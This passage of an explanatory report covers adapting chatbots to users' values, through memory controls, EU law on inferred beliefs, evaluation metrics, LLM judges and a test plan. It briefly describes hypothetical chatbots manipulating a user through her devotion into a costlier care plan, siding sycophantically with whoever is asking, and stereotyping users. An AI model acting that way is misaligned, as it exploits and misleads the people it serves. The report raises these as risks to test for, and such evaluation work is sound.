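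Anthropic comes closest to asking users before storing a belief. In August 2026, it announced in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* that Claude would not store information about health, ethnicity, religion, politics and similar subjects by default. Users who opt in approve the category in advance rather than each belief, and see a notice each time Claude saves something of this kind. If the daughter's faith guides her decisions but she doesn't opt in, she must explain it in each conversation. Otherwise, she may get advice based on the model's default framing.

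A value such as "puts independence before family" may not count as sensitive, although it could change the advice she gets more than an allergy would. *Personalize-then-Store* (2026) suggests letting users review proposed memories before the system stores them, but doesn't test the idea. Reviewing every entry would be tiresome, so a chatbot could ask users to review only values and sensitive inferences. For example, it could ask, "You said your mother rings too often. Was that about this week, or should I remember that you want more distance?" The daughter can then correct the inference before it does harm.

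There is little evidence that people use these controls. In the study by Jain and colleagues, 6 of the 38 students deleted exchanges they didn't want the researchers to have, removing 14 requests out of about 3,400. This is weak evidence about memory settings, because the students had agreed to share their data and there were no wrong beliefs about them to correct. People do want the information kept current. For *Leveraging Participatory Personas for Reflexive Co-design of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Guan, Giri and colleagues (2026) consulted 38 young people, parents and care professionals about chatbots for well-being. Participants stressed that such systems should keep updating what they store about a user's situation.

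A control inside the answer will probably reach more people than one on a settings page. Jain and colleagues suggest showing the memory profile at the top of the chat and marking which details shaped each answer. ChatGPT's "Sources" does some of this, but OpenAI warns that it may not show every factor. If the daughter sees "Used: values independence from her family" under advice to take the job, she can object before following it.

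A system also has to stop using information that a user deletes. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) includes tests of whether a system avoids information that the user has explicitly removed or that has gone out of date. Developers should run the same check on inferences drawn from that information. If the daughter deletes the March complaint, the system should also delete the inference "values independence from her family", unless other evidence supports it.

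### European law on inferred beliefs

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 9 prohibits processing personal data that reveal a person's ethnic origin, political opinions, or religious or philosophical beliefs, as well as data about health or sexual orientation. The most obvious exception for a chatbot is the user's explicit consent.

The prohibition can cover inferences. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian rule that required officials to publish the name of their spouse or partner (C-184/20). It held that Article 9 applied because readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation from the name. In a 2023 case about Meta (C-252/21), it added that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. A company that stores a guess about the daughter's religion therefore can't avoid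 Article 9 by showing that the guess was wrong.

Most value profiles are harder to classify. "Values achievement" probably reveals no philosophical belief in the legal sense, while "puts her parents first because her faith requires it" clearly reveals a religious one. "Puts family first" falls between them. The entry "her mother fell twice last winter" raises another problem because it is health data about someone who may never have used the chatbot, and the daughter's consent does not count as her mother's.

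Inferences about an identifiable user are personal data even when they aren't sensitive. The GDPR gives people the right to see this data, to have errors corrected and, under certain conditions, to have the data erased or to object to its use. Letting users see and edit what a system remembers about them therefore helps developers meet their legal duties. Developers should check the text in force, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR that included a new exception for some sensitive data in AI systems.

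Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. This ban applies only if the technique distorts people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Article 5 also bans systems that cause such harm by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

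This ban does not cover ordinary adaptation to a user's values or a default framing that nobody designed to manipulate. Article 5 also forbids some systems that infer religious or political beliefs from biometric data such as faces, but that prohibition does not apply to inferences from chats.

"Weaponized empathy" is a harder case. For example, a home-care company's chatbot might use the daughter's devotion to sell her a more expensive plan. The AI Act's ban could apply if the chatbot deceives her into spending her savings, but the harm is probably too small if she only pays a little more than she needed to. The EU's older directive on unfair commercial practices may cover that overpayment, because it forbids traders to mislead or unduly pressure consumers into purchases and doesn't require significant harm.

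## Testing whether the adaptation serves users

After adapting a chatbot to users' values, a developer still has to find out whether users are better off. A request calls for adaptation if a good answer depends on the user's priorities. Most requests don't, and the chatbot should answer those the same way for everyone. When a request does call for adaptation, there are four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Example |
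|---|---|
| Adapted when it should | The eldest daughter asks whether to take the job abroad, and the chatbot gives most weight to her parents' care, as she asked |
| Adapted when it should not | She asks how long a visa takes, and the chatbot adds that her parents will miss her |
| Failed to adapt | She asks about the job, and the chatbot ignores the priorities she stated |
| Adapted to the wrong value or the wrong reading | It puts her independence first because she once complained about her mother's calls, or it weighs up the job when she wanted a letter |

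A single satisfaction score hides these differences. Suppose two chatbots each answer 100 requests, 20 of which call for adaptation, and users are satisfied with 90 answers from each. The first chatbot's ten bad answers all brought up family in response to questions about visas and recipes. The second gave all ten of its bad answers to users facing serious decisions, who were half of the users who needed adaptation. Both score 90%, but the first should adapt less often and the second needs to handle serious decisions better.

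Satisfaction scores also miss effects that users don't notice, such as the shift in priorities that Rahman and colleagues measured.

### Why rare requests lead to false alarms

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 requests call for adaptation. The chatbot detects 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Adapted | Left alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls for adaptation | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Doesn't call for it | about 48 | about 902 | 950 |

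About half of adaptations are unwarranted. The detector is correct on 94.8% of requests, but a chatbot that never adapted would be correct on about 95%. If the detector also caught the five requests it misses, 49% of adaptations would still be unwarranted. Cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% instead would reduce the unwarranted share to 17%.

Some of the 45 answers may also be adapted to the wrong value. If the chatbot picks the right value 80% of the time, only 36 of its 93 adaptations serve the user. The rate of 50 in 1,000 may also be too high an estimate for decisions about values, because under 1% of the chats that Poole and Jahanbakhsh sampled were requests for personal advice. With ten such requests in 1,000, a chatbot using the same detector would adapt nine answers correctly and about 50 wrongly.

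Current models probably raise many more false alarms than this. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) paired facts from real users' conversations with new prompts. Three people and five language models then judged whether each fact about the user should affect the answer. Each person answered yes for about 20% of the 3,969 pairs, and the models answered yes for 40% to 60%.

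Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most precise of the five. It flagged 84% of the facts that most of the raters considered relevant but, judging from its reported scores, also about 31% of the irrelevant ones. At those rates, it would adapt 42 of the 1,000 answers correctly and about 290 wrongly. This estimate is rough because the study scored single facts instead of whole requests. Training a small model on the raters' judgments reduced the share of irrelevant facts it flagged to about 9%, but the trained model missed a third of the relevant ones.

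### Measuring value match

Researchers usually compare the user's value profile with a language model's ratings of the values in the answer. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the values:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of values, and *d* is the difference between a value's rank for the user and its rank in the answer. The result is 1 if the orders are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose the chatbot writes two answers for the daughter.

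| Value | Her rank | Rank in the career answer | Rank in the family answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Self-direction in action | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Achievement | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Interpersonal conformity | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Each answer ranks two values one place out, so the sum of *d*² is 2 and both score ρ = 1 − 12 ÷ 60 = 0.8. But the career answer puts her own choices above her parents' care, while the family answer only confuses two values that matter less to her. The measure also fails when a text expresses no values. Epstein and colleagues note that two raters who both give every value a zero agree perfectly, yet their rank correlation is undefined.

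Top-value overlap is the share of the user's *k* highest values that are also among the answer's *k* highest. With *k* = 1, the career answer scores 0 and the family answer scores 1. With *k* = 2, both score 1. The best method that Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested had an overlap of 0.41 for the top value, so most of its answers emphasised another value more than the user's top one. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) instead divides the number of shared values by the number of distinct values across both lists, so two lists of two that share one value score 1/3 rather than 1/2.

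Neither measure shows how much more one value counts than another. For that, researchers turn the user's priorities and the answer's emphasis into shares that add up to 1, here called *P* and *Q*, and calculate the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ × KL(*P*, *M*) + ½ × KL(*Q*, *M*)

*M* is the average of *P* and *Q*, and KL(*P*, *M*) is the sum of *P* × log(*P* ÷ *M*) over all the values. Suppose the daughter gives caring a weight of 0.8 and self-direction 0.2, and their shares in an answer are 0.6 and 0.4. *M* is then (0.7, 0.3), and the divergence, using natural logarithms, is ½ × 0.026 + ½ × 0.023, or about 0.024. The rank correlation would be 1, because the two values are in the same order in the answer as in her weights. An answer with shares of 0.2 and 0.8 would have a divergence of 0.19. The maximum is about 0.69, for an answer that expresses none of her values.

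Some researchers report the square root of the divergence, called the Jensen-Shannon distance, which would be 0.16 instead of 0.024 for the same answer. Wu and Bodhwani therefore ask authors to state which measure they use and the base of the logarithm.

### A perfect match can be bad advice

Suppose the daughter asks for a letter requesting a later start, and the chatbot replies, "Your parents need you, and this is your decision, so don't let anyone talk you out of it. Turn the job down today." The reply puts caring first and self-direction second, so it could get the top score on all three measures. But it doesn't include the letter she asked for, and it ignores the chance that the firm would wait.

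Evaluators need to score separately whether the answer did what the user asked, whether its facts are right, and whether it left out anything that could change the user's decision. They can check for omissions by listing the essential facts for each test prompt in advance.

Yao and colleagues found that general questionnaires are a poor guide to users' priorities in a concrete situation, so an answer that matches one perfectly could also misrepresent the user. A better test is to compare the answer with priorities the user stated for this decision before seeing any answer.

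### Who should judge the answers

Only the user knows whether an answer addressed what she wanted, so tests without real users can miss a lot. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) built a research assistant that infers a profile from papers a researcher has chosen and tailors its reports to that profile. It did well in tests with simulated users and LLM judges. Then 21 computer science researchers tried it in 90-minute interviews. They were satisfied with 73% of its output, but their complaints included nine common kinds of error that the earlier tests had missed. For example, some profiles made claims about all of a researcher's work that were true of only a few papers.

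Balepur and colleagues then asked four LLM judges to predict which outputs the researchers had liked. None did better than always guessing the most common answer. The study concerned research reports, so it is only indirect evidence about personal advice. But few studies test personalisation with real end users. Only two of the 31 papers on personalisation at ACL 2025, a major language technology conference, did so.

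Users are bad at noticing what an answer leaves out. When the assistant highlighted nothing for a feature the researchers had requested, some of them assumed that no such material existed. An independent reviewer with a list of essential facts is more likely to catch omissions.

Members of the user's community can tell whether advice is realistic where she lives, such as whether an uncle would expect her to consult him first, but not whether she shares the community's values. Strangers have a similar limitation. Zhang and colleagues' raters judged 54.6% of personalised answers no better than generic ones, but they were rating on behalf of other people and agreed only modestly (weighted kappa of 0.31).

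Studies differ on how closely LLM judges agree with human raters. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), a judge agreed with the majority of human raters in 90% of comparisons, but the raters were graduate students, not the users. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.87 between a judge and two people who rated over-personalisation. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a judge and human raters preferred the same answer in 97.5% of 2,830 pairs. But the best judge that Zhang and colleagues tested correlated at only about 0.37 with their raters, and all five judges gave higher scores than people did.

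The tasks probably explain much of this difference. In the two studies with the closest agreement, people and models applied the same written criteria. The pairs in *Personalized RewardBench* were also easy to tell apart, since human raters gave the better answers an average of 0.97 out of 1 and the worse ones 0.12. Zhang and colleagues asked the harder question of whether a personalised answer improved on a decent generic one. So an LLM judge can probably check whether an answer mentions the mother's falls, but it is a weak guide to whether the answer helped the daughter.

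LLM judges can also reward answers that only seem personalised. In *APM* (2026), telling a model to act as if it knew the user well raised its personalisation score by 369%, although the model had no information about the user. Giving the judge a user profile reduced this effect but didn't remove it. Some evidence also supports Poole and Jahanbakhsh's suspicion that their judge marked answers down for the values they expressed. The judge gave lower logic scores to answers written for users with personal priorities than to those for users with social ones (3.68 against 3.86), even when the only adaptation was an instruction about which values to emphasise.

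Simulated users, which are language models playing people, are riskier still. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models people's demographic details and had them predict those people's survey answers. On questions from the World Values Survey, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than a simple lookup of how people with the same details usually answer. They also exaggerated the influence of identity. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. A chatbot that stereotypes its users could pass a test with simulated users like these, because the simulated users would fit the stereotypes.

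Simulated users also match real users less well for some groups than for others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real customers of a retail assistant. The assistant's success rate with simulated customers differed from its rate with real ones by an average of 11.7 points for speakers of standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American English. Changing which model simulated the customer moved the success rate by up to 9 points.

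Simulations may improve if they start from measured values. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) built simulated respondents from value profiles instead of demographic details. This improved predictions of national survey answers, most of all for under-represented populations. The method is promising for estimating what a population thinks, but it doesn't show whether an answer served one person. For now, simulated users are best for finding obvious faults before real people try the product.

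### What MVPBench measures

*MVPBench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) contains 24,020 questions based on the preferences of 1,500 people in 75 countries, labelled with seven "values": creativity, fluency, factuality, diversity, safety, personalisation and helpfulness. These mostly describe a good answer rather than what matters in someone's life, so two eldest daughters could have the same seven labels and disagree completely about the job.

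GPT-4o wrote the questions, each with one answer that fits the person's preferences and one that contradicts them. The model being tested receives the question and the person's profile, such as age, education and country of birth, but not the preferences. A language model then judges whether the tested model's answer fits those preferences. A model therefore scores well by giving answers that are good in general or by making lucky guesses from demographic details.

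The scores vary widely between groups. GPT-4o's answers fitted users' preferences 97.2% of the time in Turkey and 5.6% in Brazil. Among East Asian users, it scored 100% for ages 55 to 64 and 0% for those 65 and over. Small groups are a more likely explanation than culture, because 1,500 people in 75 countries is an average of 20 per country. Liang and colleagues caution that the results describe their sample, not whole nations.

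They also trained Llama 2 models on the data. In about 99.6% of cases, training made the models lean at least slightly further towards the preferred answer, but only 20% to 31% of the trained models' answers closely resembled it. Wu and Bodhwani warn more generally against confusing movement towards a target with matching it.

### Matching a population

Tests of distributional alignment check whether a model gives each answer as often as a population does. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) trained a small Llama model on the spread of Americans' answers to opinion questions. Jo used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the model's probabilities would have to move along the answer scale to match people's. On questions the model hadn't seen, the average distance fell from 0.22 before training to 0.13 afterwards. But training on answers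 from the game show *Family Feud* reduced the model's creative ability, so developers should also test unrelated skills.

A model can score well overall but never express a view that some people hold. Suppose 70% of people would tell the daughter to stay, 20% would tell her to go and 10% would tell her to negotiate a later start, while a model gives these answers 70%, 30% and 0% of the time. The total variation distance is half the sum of the differences, here ½ × (0 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. This distance is small even though the model never suggests negotiating. Wu and Bodhwani use a similar example to argue that evaluators should check rare answers separately.

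These tests are more useful for checking which views a side-by-side answer leaves out than for checking whether the daughter got advice suited to her, which even a perfect match wouldn't show.

### Following users over time

The field studies of 2025 and 2026 are short. Akbulut and colleagues followed people for five days, Jain and colleagues for two weeks, and Yun and colleagues for about a month. None tested whether advice adapted to people's values led to decisions they still supported months later. Balepur and colleagues call for longer studies, partly because people's requests depend on what they think a system can do, and their beliefs about this change as they use it.

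A useful study would randomly assign people to a default chatbot, an adapted one or one that asks questions, and contact them again after one, three and six months. Researchers could ask participants what they decided, whether they stand by it and what they wish they had known. The last question matters most if the chatbot has influenced what participants approve of.

### A test plan

Testers should start with real requests from people who have agreed to take part. Before seeing any answers, participants state what they want from each request and which values, if any, should affect the answer. They then compare answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* randomised the order of the answers and kept their lengths similar, and both precautions also apply here.

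| Test | What to compare | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Matched prompts | The same request with only a name, dialect or other identity cue changed | Facts, warnings or recommendations differ more than they do between repeated runs of one prompt |
| Value-neutral controls | Questions about visas, salaries or medicine, with and without a value profile | The substance changes |
| Change of narrator | The daughter's own account of a quarrel with her brother, and the same events told about "Person A" | The chatbot sides with whoever is asking |
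| Dissenters | Answers for people whose own values differ from their community's | The answer follows the community |
| Long conversations | The same question early on and 40 turns later, including after the user changes her mind | The chatbot uses the old priority, or gives way to repetition without a new reason |
| Simply asking | The default, an inferred profile and one question about priorities | The inferred profile does no better than the question |

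The change of narrator comes from *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), which rewrote Reddit disputes in the third person. Testers can find people whose values differ from their community's by asking them about both, as Yao and colleagues did.

Testers should count the four outcomes separately for each group and report the worst-served group beside the average. Suppose a chatbot uses the wrong values for 2% of 900 users who agree with their community and 30% of 100 dissenters. The overall error rate is only 4.8%. Testers also need to include enough users from each small group. If they see no failures among 20 users, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. They would need about 300 users without a failure to be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1%.

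The developer should stop a release, whatever the averages are, if changing only an identity cue removes a fact or warning that the user needs, and does so again when testers repeat the prompts. Users can't correct this error because they don't know that anything is missing. If dissenters do worse with an inferred profile than with the default, the developer should remove the profile but could still release the version that asks. The same applies if the profile does no better than asking, because asking requires less private information and lets the daughter answer for herself.
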